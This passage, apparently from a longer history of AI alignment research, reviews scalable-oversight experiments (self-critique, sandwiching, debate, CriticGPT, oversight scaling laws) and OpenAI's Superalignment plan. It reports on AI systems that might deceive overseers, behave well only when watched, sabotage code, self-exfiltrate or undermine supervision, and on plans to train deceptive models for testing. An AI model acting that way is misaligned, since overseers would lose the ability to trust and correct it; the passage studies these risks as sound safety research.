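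Mistakes also accumulated, because errors in the lowest-level summaries passed upwards, and summaries of full books scored well below the summaries at any single step. Training on the higher levels did little to correct this, since a model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. These were one model's factual mistakes, whereas the preservation assumption is mainly about misaligned helpers. They still show that errors can build up in ordinary language, even though errors stayed under control in the 2018 experiment with exact answers.

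The project also provided data on the evaluation assumption. On short passages, people could compare two summaries in about a third of the time it took to write one. Once the researchers had between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, further comparisons improved the model far more than further written summaries. Judging therefore took less effort than writing, on a task that any of these people could have done themselves with enough time to read the book.

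### Finding flaws with a model's help

The next year, another OpenAI team tested whether a model can help people judge its own work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to answer questions about a passage and to criticize the answers. In one example, the passage is a story about a king in the video game Minecraft. A model asked to describe the setting answers that it is a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

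The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in such answers. Some worked alone and others saw eight critiques by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50 percent more flaws. When the answer came from the model, people working alone found at least one flaw in 54 percent of cases and people with help in 78 percent. The average rating was 5.6 out of 7 without help and 4.9 with it.

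A longer list of flaws could just mean that people were accepting bad criticism. To check this, the researchers had some participants write misleading answers with a subtle flaw and record what it was. Other participants found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with help. The people who planted the flaws judged about the same share of all criticisms valid in both conditions (73 and 71 percent). So the help did make people better at finding real flaws, though they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

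The participants had the full passage, so no information was hidden from them. The task also tested little skill, since a person could do all of it in about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues warned that a good result on such an easy task might not carry over to hard ones. The model seems mainly to have made people more thorough.

### What a model detects and what it can explain

Critiques help only if the model can put the flaw into words. A teacher may sense that an essay is weak without being able to explain why, and the same could be true of a model. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities, which they called generating, discriminating and critiquing. To measure all three on one scale, they had the model write two answers to a question and used each ability to choose between the answers.

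| Ability | Which of the two answers the test keeps |
|---|---|
| Generating | Either one, at random |
| Discriminating | The one that the model rates less likely to have a flaw |
| Critiquing | The one whose flaw, as described by the model, a person considers less serious |

If selecting answers by the model's own judgment of their quality gives better results than taking whatever it generates, the model can recognize some of its own bad work. If this also gives better results than having a person select answers with the help of the model's critiques, the model is detecting problems that it does not explain to the person.

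Both discriminating and critiquing beat choosing at random, except on tasks the models could not do at all. This supports the evaluation assumption for models judging themselves. Discriminating beat critiquing on the summaries and a logic puzzle, but critiquing did better on addition and a set of reading questions. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, whose flaws were harder to find. But on the summaries, the gap between discriminating and critiquing stayed about the same as the models grew.

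This gap is a mild, measurable version of the problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", where a model's calculations contain a fact that it does not report. The gap could also arise because a model recognizes the style of a careless writer and lowers its rating without detecting any particular flaw, so it has none to explain.

### Sandwiching

None of this gave researchers an independent way to tell whether an assisted judgement was right, because the same sort of people supplied both the judgements and the standard. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who later that year worked on the vault problem with Christiano, proposed a design called sandwiching that provides such a check. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the results at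 the end.

Her example was medical advice. A language model has learned from a great deal of medical research, but also from outdated findings and amateur opinion. She asked whether a group of people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors would then check how well the group had done.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version at Anthropic in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and published answers were used in place of experts. Both tests were multiple choice, with four options per question. One used specialized exam questions from the MMLU collection. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words and gave participants five minutes for each.

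| Correct answers | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. On the stories, the model mostly made up for a lack of time. The exam questions are more relevant, because people often lacked the knowledge to answer them. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. They asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model would contradict itself.

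The participants also became overconfident. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 percent. When the group's combined confidence reached 99 percent, the highest possible, its answer was right only 81 percent of the time. Some participants had believed plausible but false claims that they could not check. For an overseer, overconfidence is worse than an ordinary mistake, because people normally stop checking when they are highly confident.

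The study had only five participants on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group who had done better alone than the model. Sandwiching requires a model that outperforms the unaided participants, but the exclusions may also have removed the people whom the model helped least. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which people overseeing a very capable system could not count on.

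### Debates about a hidden story

In debate, one of the two models tries to mislead the judge, whereas the model in the sandwiching experiment was only unreliable. In the first debate trials on the QuALITY stories, people argued both sides, and the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, one trial found debate useful with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4, and another reported promising results with language models as debaters and judges.

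*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also reported good results with model debaters. Two copies of a model read a story and argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or another model, never saw the story. A tool marked every quotation that matched the text exactly, and judges were told to trust only those.

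The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that a separate model expected a judge to prefer. Like the judge, this model had not read the story. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters also won more often when they argued for the true answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. This result directly supports the honesty assumption, though only in one setting.

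Much of the effect depended on the quotations. Judges did worse when the researchers removed them and left only the arguments. Without checked quotations, a liar could invent another version of the story. Judges did better with the quotations alone than with both, so for the model judge in this comparison, the arguments themselves helped the liar more than the honest debater.

The models may also have been bad at arguing for wrong answers. Their developers had trained them to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when they were defending the wrong side. When human judges reached the wrong verdict, the most common cause was that the honest debater had chosen weak quotations. Letting the judges ask questions did not help, although Irving and Askell's trials had suggested it would.

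### The same debates with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate helps with other kinds of advantage. They used nine sets of questions, three of which involved an article that the judge could not see. The other six included mathematics, logic, science and images. In these, the judge and debaters had the same information, but the debaters were usually the stronger model.

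On the questions with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. It helped by passing on information from the article, but giving the judge the article itself helped more, even when the judge was a weak model.

With nothing hidden, most of the benefit disappeared. The table shows the results for text questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both debaters.

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
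|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The middle two rows matter most, because these judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate helped these judges only slightly or not at all. Longer debates made no difference. Telling judges to reason step by step either had no effect or made them worse, perhaps because they then paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

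The researchers remained hopeful because developers train models far more to answer questions than to judge arguments, so practice at judging might reveal a benefit that these models could not show. Debaters in this study and in Khan and colleagues' main trials were also only instructed to debate, whereas the 2018 proposal calls for training them through wins and losses. Still, debate worked best when the judge lacked access to a text, which is the case that matters least to the proposal.

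### An adviser who is wrong

Most people who use a language model ask one model and decide whether to believe it, rather than hold a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the same structure as consultancy. In earlier trials with human consultants, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant hid the relevant evidence.

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer, as it would in ordinary use. It chose correctly for 88 percent of the questions with an article, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of those with images. Judges who heard only from this model were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed with it would score 88 percent on the questions with an article but catch none of its mistakes. Training the model on such verdicts would reward it for the answers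 it already chose.

When a second model argued for the other answer, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. On the questions with an article, the single adviser gave higher accuracy overall, since it was usually right. Whether debate is worth using therefore depends on how much worse it is to reward a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In training, rewarding a wrong answer is probably worse, because the model learns to repeat it.

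The 2026 paper suggests treating the person as a checker who makes mistakes, whereas the theorems behind debate assumed a judge who makes none. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and anyone applying the method has to supply limits on both rates.

### A critic for computer programs

The clearest case of a model helping through greater skill is in programming, where a reviewer can see every line of code and still miss a mistake. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, to criticize code written by ChatGPT.

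One example is a program that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". Files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass, so an attacker could use that folder to get around the restriction. A reviewer might read that line several times without noticing the problem, but can confirm it in seconds once the critic points it out. The recursion in the 2018 proposals relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

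To train the critic, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The team asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF. Knowing a bug's location made it much easier to tell a good critique from one that only sounded good. For code without inserted bugs, people agreed less on the rankings, and critics trained on those rankings were worse.

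CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though the contractors typically reported five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred the model's to the person's more than 80 percent of the time, and 63 percent of the time when the bugs had arisen naturally. McAleese and colleagues did not claim that the model would beat the best reviewers. They thought the unaided contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, because they did not know some of the software.

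CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Most of those tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had been trained mainly on code.

But the critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would not have made alone. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered what the model had found. This filtering works as long as people can still tell real bugs from invented ones.

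### When both sides improve

A single experiment shows how one judge copes with one model, but developers also need to know what happens as both improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by researchers at MIT, treats oversight as a contest between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model trying to get past it, called the Houdini. Each model gets a rating in each role, as in chess. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher than the Guard, the Guard has a 1 in 11 chance of winning.

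The researchers compared how much each role gained from general ability. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at fooling them. In a game about hidden flaws in code, the attacker gained more than the inspector because more capable attackers were better at writing sabotaged programs that worked. The sabotage in their working programs was no harder to detect.

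They then calculated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies their formula to two invented games in which the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. An overseer facing a model of equal ability wins half the time in the even game and 10 times out of 11 in the favourable game.

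| Number of steps | Even game | Favourable game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Dividing the climb into steps makes failure more likely in the even game. In the favourable game, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two because each step adds another chance to fail. A chain of overseers therefore helps only if the overseer already has an advantage in the task.

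At the same 400-point difference, the researchers estimated a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three games they had measured. All four rates were lower at larger differences. These estimates were calculated from short games, not obtained by training one model with another. The researchers also assumed that a model that has lost to its overseer can be trusted to oversee the next one, which is the preservation assumption. Even so, failing about half the time in the best of the four games is far from acceptable for a system that could do serious harm.

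### Changing a judge's mind

Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that people would vote for whatever they already believed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this by comparing judges' answers before and after a debate, with precautions against judges already knowing the answer. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Those who were less sure of their first answer improved more, and answers given with high confidence after the debate were more reliable.

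That is good evidence that debate can overcome a mistaken first opinion, though more than two in five answers were still wrong. The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant and may be chance. Results for weaker language models ranged from clear improvement to clear harm. In the earlier experiments, Kenton and colleagues used only language models as judges, and Khan and colleagues found that people judged better under every method. Debate may therefore work better with human judges than tests with weak models suggest.

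*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to how the 2018 proposal would use debate. It uses the judge's verdicts as reward labels, and the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, with no article withheld. It reports that debate helps a weak judge in this setting, but more accurate labels do not show that a model trained on them becomes more honest.

### Questions that lead back to themselves

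In nearly all these experiments, a judge could ultimately check something concrete, such as a quotation, a line of code or a digit in a sum. Saunders and colleagues warned that some tasks may offer nothing a judge can check directly. Suppose someone asks a model how to deal with climate change and wants help judging the answer. The helper might reply that the plan is sound if a carbon tax would not cause a recession. To judge that claim, the person needs to know how the economy would develop with and without the tax, which depends partly on how much damage a warmer climate would do. Each question is about as hard as the one it was meant to settle, and asking another helper would only add one more question.

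## The Superalignment plan, July 2023, and its 2022 drafts

OpenAI's critic and summarizer models helped people judge fairly ordinary work. From 2022, the company's alignment team wanted to use such help for alignment research itself. If people could train an AI system to do this research well, it might find methods that people had not found. In July 2023, OpenAI made this its plan for controlling AI systems much smarter than people and called it Superalignment.

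### Research assistants in the 2018 paper

Parts of the idea were already in the recursive reward modeling paper. Leike and colleagues aimed for a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of something that is good enough to use, rather than a solution to every safety problem. They pointed out that physicists understand enough to get people to the moon, even though they have not unified gravity with the other forces. They thought it would be enough if people could say with confidence that new systems were more aligned than current ones.

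In 2018, Leike and colleagues already used an agent that writes research papers as an example, though only of an agent whose work is hard to judge. In a passage on training agents to imitate people, they doubted that imitation could compete with other methods in the long term, but said imitators might still be useful as "research assistants" for other alignment work. These were side remarks, and people were still supposed to find the alignment method themselves.

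### From a method to a machine

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, as Daniel Filan recounts in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview for the podcast AXRP. In March 2022 Leike published *A minimal viable product for alignment* on his blog. The phrase now referred to an AI system instead of a training method. The system would be only just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning stronger systems.

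Leike argued that people can solve only a small share of all problems, and may be unable to find a permanent solution to alignment. A machine might still find one. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. People might ask it for a hundred research ideas, or a million, and keep the best.

Choosing the best idea requires the evaluation assumption. In its defense, Leike also argued that if people could not recognize a good proposal even with AI help, they would fail to adopt good proposals from human researchers too. That is true, but a million machine-made ideas are harder to judge safely than a few human ones, because the most convincing of a million may well be wrong. Christiano had worried about the same problem with his approval-directed agents.

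In the discussion under the post, one alignment researcher said that building weak AI systems to help with alignment was extremely important and might make the researcher's own work irrelevant in the long term. The researcher also saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail", but considered getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly, and so thought people should do both.

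### OpenAI's plan of August 2022

Five months later, Leike's employer, OpenAI, made his idea part of its published strategy. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed training AI systems with human feedback, then training systems to help people evaluate, and finally training systems to do alignment research.

Human feedback was already working well. OpenAI had used about 20,000 hours of it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. This training used less than 2 percent of the computation that had gone into GPT-3, and people preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger that lacked this training. OpenAI did not expect human feedback alone to be enough for AGI, because it works only if people can judge what the system does.

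OpenAI's main approach to tasks that people could not judge directly was recursive reward modeling. Its examples included the book summaries, the critiques, and a model that searched the web and gave quotations and links so that people could check its answers.

In the last part, OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. Its new goal was instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people could. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work, until the system was doing almost all the thinking.

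OpenAI expected such a system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one because it would need human-level ability only in the relevant subjects. Language models seemed suitable because they had already learned a great deal about human values from the internet and did not pursue goals of their own, and because much alignment research consists of writing text and code.

The post acknowledged several weaknesses in the plan. Using AI assistants for evaluation might amplify subtle biases and vulnerabilities in those assistants, and lessons from existing models might not apply if the technology changed abruptly. OpenAI admitted that it was investing too little in robustness (making systems behave well in unusual conditions) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). It also acknowledged that the hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal,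 as Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019. Finally, the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless properly aligned. This last concern became the main objection to the plan.

### Reasons for optimism

OpenAI's plan drew many responses. According to *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, written that December, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares encouraged readers to write up their own views of the plan.

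The same month, Leike gave five reasons for optimism about alignment in a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. He argued that AI had developed in a helpful direction, the goal was modest, evaluating research was easier than producing it, researchers could measure their progress, and language models would become smart enough to do useful research.

A few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would have had little information about human values, whereas people could talk to language models, which already had information about what people cared about. Learning from human feedback had also gone better than Leike expected. When he worked on the 2017 preference experiments, he thought the method had a reasonable chance of failing, because using one neural network to train another was unreliable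 at the time.

This is good evidence about tasks that people can judge, but weaker evidence about the tasks the plan was meant for. OpenAI itself had written that aligning its commercial models was much easier than aligning AGI, because most of its customers' tasks were not very hard to supervise. A model could also know human values without acting on them. Leike compared this danger to a very competent sociopath, who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

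### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist. The team aimed to spend no more than four years solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, and thought it could arrive within the decade.

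OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, including hardware it had ordered but not yet received. *AISN #14*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, called this the largest single commitment that any leading AI laboratory or government had made to alignment. Leike told Filan that the team had about 20 people and would probably never have more than a hundred. The plan needed so much computing power because most of the team's researchers would eventually be copies of an AI system.

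OpenAI's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which it would then run on a very large scale to "iteratively align superintelligence". Leike expected the first version to work out how to align a better version of itself, not to work on superintelligence straight away. The better version would then continue the research.

Leike gave a rough timetable. By mid-2025 the team would know which techniques could make the automated researcher trustworthy, leaving mostly engineering work. By mid-2026 the automated researcher would be nearly finished, and the team would spend the last year on the problem of superintelligence. The timetable depended on models that did not exist yet. The team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research, but it was not smart enough to be very useful. Leike was not worried that models might improve more slowly, because the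 problem would then be less urgent too.

A "roughly human-level" system could be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-4, for example, could recall more facts than any person but was worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. Leike expected AI systems to take over research one type of task at a time. He thought the AI industry would automate running experiments anyway, so his team would concentrate on harder tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run.

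Leike wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the work. The last few percent matter because the work left to people limits how much the team can produce. If people still did 10 percent of the work, the team could produce at most ten times as much as before, however fast its AI systems were. At 1 percent the limit is a hundred times as much, and at 0.1 percent a thousand.

### Training the researcher

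The plan to make the researcher trustworthy began with a training method that combined AI-assisted oversight with a study of how models generalize to tasks unlike those in their training.

The team planned to try debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling for oversight and compare the results. The comparison is difficult because nobody has a set of correct answers for alignment research. Leike therefore saw limits to sandwiching, in which experts evaluate what non-experts have achieved with a model's help. Alignment experts are few and disagree about a great deal. The non-experts also need some knowledge of the subject. In a preliminary trial, people who could not program tried to find faults in code with an assistant's help but did not know what to ask it.

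He preferred trials like those of Saunders and colleagues, in which researchers plant flaws in a piece of work. They can also train a model to tell the damaged version from the original, and compare the flaws it detects with those its critiques mention.

Leike thought it would be reassuring if there were only a small gap between the problems a model detects and those it reports. If a model hid malicious code in a program, a copy of that model would probably recognize the code, and would report it if copies generally report what they recognize.

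This argument requires training to draw out whatever the model knows. Leike supported it with a rough calculation, which he said was not a picture of how models really work. He supposed that a single unit in the network records whether code is bad. Each labelled example rules out about half of the other units, so about 20 examples would be enough to find it among a million. The difficulty described in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" applies here. If another unit records whether a person would think the code is bad, and the people who label the examples make no mistakes on them, both units fit the labels equally well and no number of such examples will distinguish them.

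The plan's interest in generalization reflected a change in Leike's thinking. He had previously not wanted to rely on systems behaving well in unfamiliar cases, because neural networks often do badly there and nobody understood why. He had instead wanted people to check a random sample of everything a system did, so that the unchecked work would resemble the checked work. A group under Collin Burns now set out to study whether a model that people had supervised only on easy tasks would also do well on hard ones. It published its first experiments in December 2023.

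Existing models gave mixed evidence about how well training generalizes. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions from examples that were almost all in English, but it also followed instructions in other languages. Sometimes it did so only in part. When asked in German for a summary, for example, it wrote one in English. ChatGPT's training to refuse help with crimes generalized much less well, and users could get around it by asking the model to play a role. Leike could not explain why instruction-following had generalized better than refusal.

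### Checking the result another way

The second part of the plan was validation, which uses tests that play no part in training. Separate tests are needed because a model that has learned to satisfy its trainers may do well in training without being aligned. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model.

To study the inside of a language model, a team at OpenAI had shown GPT-4 what activated each unit in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and had it explain what the unit responded to. Software then scored the explanations, so nobody had to read them all. Most were not very good. Many units respond to several unrelated ideas, and a single idea is usually spread over many units. An explanation can also fit a unit's activity well and still be wrong. The team had found a unit that responded to text about Canada. To show that it really tracked Canada,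 researchers would have to edit the text to see whether the unit switched off, and also try similar topics.

Leike thought it would be "crazy" not to pursue interpretability, since researchers can measure and alter every unit in a model exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. But he considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. The team could also use a method for training in one case and validation in another. For example, it might train one model with assisted oversight and another by generalization from easy tasks, then have each check the other's answers.

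Leike gave Filan a practical reason for wanting good measurements. He worried less about a system that everyone agreed was unsafe, because nobody would release it, than about one that was "probably fine". Suppose releasing such a system would earn a billion dollars a week, but the company waits a week because some experts are still worried. The experts run more tests, find nothing conclusive and ask for more time. The pressure to release it grows each week, although nobody knows any more about its safety. Filan added that waiting could also reduce safety if the system would have been useful for alignment research.

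The announcement said the problem would count as solved only if OpenAI could also convince the machine-learning and safety communities that it was. Leike also wanted independent auditors, because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe.

### Training a model to deceive

In the third part, the team would test its detection methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods could tell them apart from aligned ones. It did not plan to repair these models.

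The team most feared a consistent liar, a model that would behave well whenever it thought people were watching and avoid contradicting itself under questioning. Leike suspected that it is hard for a model to lie this consistently. The researchers could measure how hard by training such a model and recording how many hints and how much other help it needed before it passed their checks.

To keep this safe, the model would have a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a certain phrase or running a computer command that does nothing. Leike compared it to hiring someone to break into an office and shake the manager's hand. A successful break-in would show the company a weakness in its security without causing any loss.

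This part of the plan most directly addressed the doubts of 2019 to 2021. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a deceptive model would earn the same reward as an honest one, and the team now wanted to produce such a model and measure it. However, a test that catches a model trained to deceive may miss one that became deceptive on its own, because researchers chose the trained model's goal and designed the way it learned to lie.

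### Would such a system already be dangerous?

Filan put the main objection to Leike in the interview. An AI that is good at alignment research has to be smart, creative and able to plan towards a goal, and it has to understand very well how AI systems go wrong. A system like that sounds dangerous in itself, so people would have to align it before they could use it. Filan asked what problems would be left for it to solve if they already knew how to align it.

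Leike answered the last question convincingly. Superintelligence would be far more general than a system that only does research, and many fast copies might work together. People would also want much more certainty than experiments can give, perhaps including mathematical guarantees. Knowing how to align a human-level researcher would not resolve any of these problems.

He was less certain about the danger and said it was an empirical question which abilities would appear first as models grow. A model that knows many facts is not frightening, but one that can lie consistently or self-exfiltrate (copy itself to computers outside its developer's control) is. The team could measure these abilities and compare them with the model's usefulness for research. The plan works best if models become useful before they become dangerous, which the team could check with these measurements but not ensure.

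Leike also said the system did not need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting an experiment to follow up a paper, and combine the results themselves or by a fixed procedure. Filan replied that this seemed hard to reconcile with automating 99.9 percent of the research, because deciding what to do next requires a sense of the whole project. Leike answered that the instructions could describe the larger aim while the reward depended only on whether the next step looked good to a person, so nobody would have to wait four years to find out whether the advice had been right.

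This reduces the incentive to scheme over long periods, since training never rewards a distant result. But it moves the difficulty to the person who judges each step. Alignment experts disagree about which research directions look promising, and a system that learns to suggest promising-looking directions may not suggest good ones. Small tasks also bring back the decomposition assumption. The risk, which Ought encountered when it split up film reviews, is that something important is visible only in the whole.

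Working in small steps might make the system less capable than one trained on final results. Leike thought the team could accept that. A safer but weaker chatbot loses customers to rivals, whereas an automated researcher inside OpenAI competes only with hiring more people. This relaxes the competitiveness assumption for the researcher itself, but not for the methods it invents, which developers would still have to be willing to use, or for the deadline, which depended on how fast other developers were progressing.

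### Who checks the research?

People would have to evaluate an automated researcher's work, because even a well-behaved one can be wrong, and a deceptive one could propose a method that secretly gives AI systems more power. Leike argued that recognizing a good idea in a paper is much easier than writing the paper. He noted that peer reviewers spend far less time on a paper than its authors do, and that choosing a good smartphone is easier than building one.

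Filan pointed out that there was little agreement about what good alignment research is. Leike took this as a sign that the field was young and the problem hard. The lack of agreement is also a reason to doubt the comparison with smartphones, because a buyer soon finds out whether a phone works, whereas a method for controlling superintelligence might not get a real test until failure would do great harm.

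Filan asked whether people might train a critic to write criticism that sounds good to them instead of criticism that is correct. With its help, they would get better at spotting what merely sounds wrong and would train the next critic accordingly, and each round would look like progress. Leike called this "a really important, valid concern" and one of the main things his team had to figure out. He proposed to measure the effect with planted flaws and deliberately deceptive models.

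Filan objected that even a planted flaw shows only what people think is a flaw. Leike conceded that he should not have called the planted flaws "ground truth", but he thought researchers could become very confident that a damaged version really was worse. That confidence is reasonable for a bug in a program. In alignment research, though, the most serious mistake might be an assumption that everyone in the field shares, which nobody would think to plant.

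Quantity is also a problem. If a person can check a piece of research in one-twentieth of the time it would take to do it, and people check everything, output can rise at most twentyfold. To reach a thousandfold increase, AI systems would have to do nearly all the checking as well, or people would have to rely on small samples. Leike agreed that people could never look at all the work of millions of virtual researchers. The plan therefore needed the AI systems that did the checking to be trustworthy, in addition to the evaluation assumption.

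### Faster research of every kind

An AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making AI more capable. Leike had called this one of the main downsides of his idea in March 2022, but he gave Filan several reasons to think it was manageable. Training a large new model takes months, and the team could use the existing one in the meantime. It was also unclear how many easy improvements remained. Because far fewer people worked on alignment than on capabilities, alignment would gain more from the same amount of help.

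That last argument depends on what "the same amount" means. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If each group gets 10,000 virtual colleagues, the groups become almost equal in size. If automation instead makes every researcher a hundred times as productive, capabilities research stays ten times as large as alignment research. The outcome therefore depends on how a company divides its computing power. OpenAI had promised alignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, which is much more than alignment's share of researchers in the example but far less than half.

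*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* called Leike's response to the problem confusing. It said a company could build a research system and use it only for alignment, but this would take strong security and discipline, and OpenAI should say so if that was its plan. Otherwise, the post argued, commercial incentives would probably lead companies to use their research tools to speed up everything. The post agreed with Leike that some advances in capabilities help with alignment, but argued that this made matters worse because unaligned AGI is far easier to build than aligned AGI. If that is right, equal progress in capabilities and alignment research would not be enough.

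Leike replied to this kind of worry partly by arguing that rapid progress might come anyway. He thought it "reasonably likely" that AI would improve very fast once it could help improve itself. In his view, only automated researchers doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week could then keep up.

### Handing alignment on

After the first automated researcher, the plan becomes a chain in which each system aligns a more capable successor. The plan keeps the preservation assumption of the 2018 proposals, but its helpers also invent the methods for training their successors. In recursive reward modeling, the helper only gives advice, and the user still judges every agent.

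*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a later essay, defends such a chain. The first systems need only build a successor slightly more capable than themselves, and they might train it with the methods that had worked on them. If those methods stopped working, they might invent new ones, such as better tools for looking inside models. An AI system might understand another AI system more easily than a person could, because the two systems may "think" in the same language.

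Small steps make each handover easier but require more handovers. In the MIT calculations for simple oversight games, extra steps helped only up to a point, and only if the overseer started with an advantage. A shared language is also risky, because a misaligned researcher could use it to hide things from people. OpenAI acknowledged a similar risk in a footnote, warning that models might become able to detect and undermine their supervision during training.

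Opinions of the whole plan differed widely. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called the laboratories' general approach probably the closest thing to an actual, plausible plan. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* welcomed the money and attention but remained "deeply, deeply skeptical" because it did not see how the plan made the hard parts easier. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed at 85 percent, up from about 60 percent a year before. A play-money prediction market gave a 15 percent chance of the harder goal, success within four years.

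Neither side could cite a decisive experiment in 2023, because they disagreed about systems more capable than any that existed. Leike still saw this limit years later, saying in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers were doing alignment "on easy mode" as long as models were not really superhuman.

### What the Superalignment plan changed

The Superalignment plan took the evaluation assumption from recursive reward modeling and applied it to alignment research, where it is especially hard to test. It also kept the preservation assumption and extended it, since each system would help design its successor's training. Decomposition became one tool among several, and the honesty assumption mattered only if the team used debate. The judge assumption now applied to people reviewing research, though they would never see most of it. The competitiveness assumption became less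 strict for the automated researcher because it did not have to compete in a market.

The training assumption changed the most. Earlier proposals had left it to other methods or listed it as an open problem, while the Superalignment plan devoted much of its effort to testing it. The plan also added the assumption that AI systems would become useful for alignment research before they became too dangerous to use for it. In 2018 human researchers had expected to find a method themselves that would work for systems far beyond their own ability, but under the new plan they had only to align the first system that could look for such a method.

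## Weak-to-strong generalization, December 2023

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all help people judge work they could not judge alone. In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments on a different approach, which gives the supervisor no extra help. The team tested whether a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's flawed labels can still do better than that supervisor, a result called weak-to-strong generalization.

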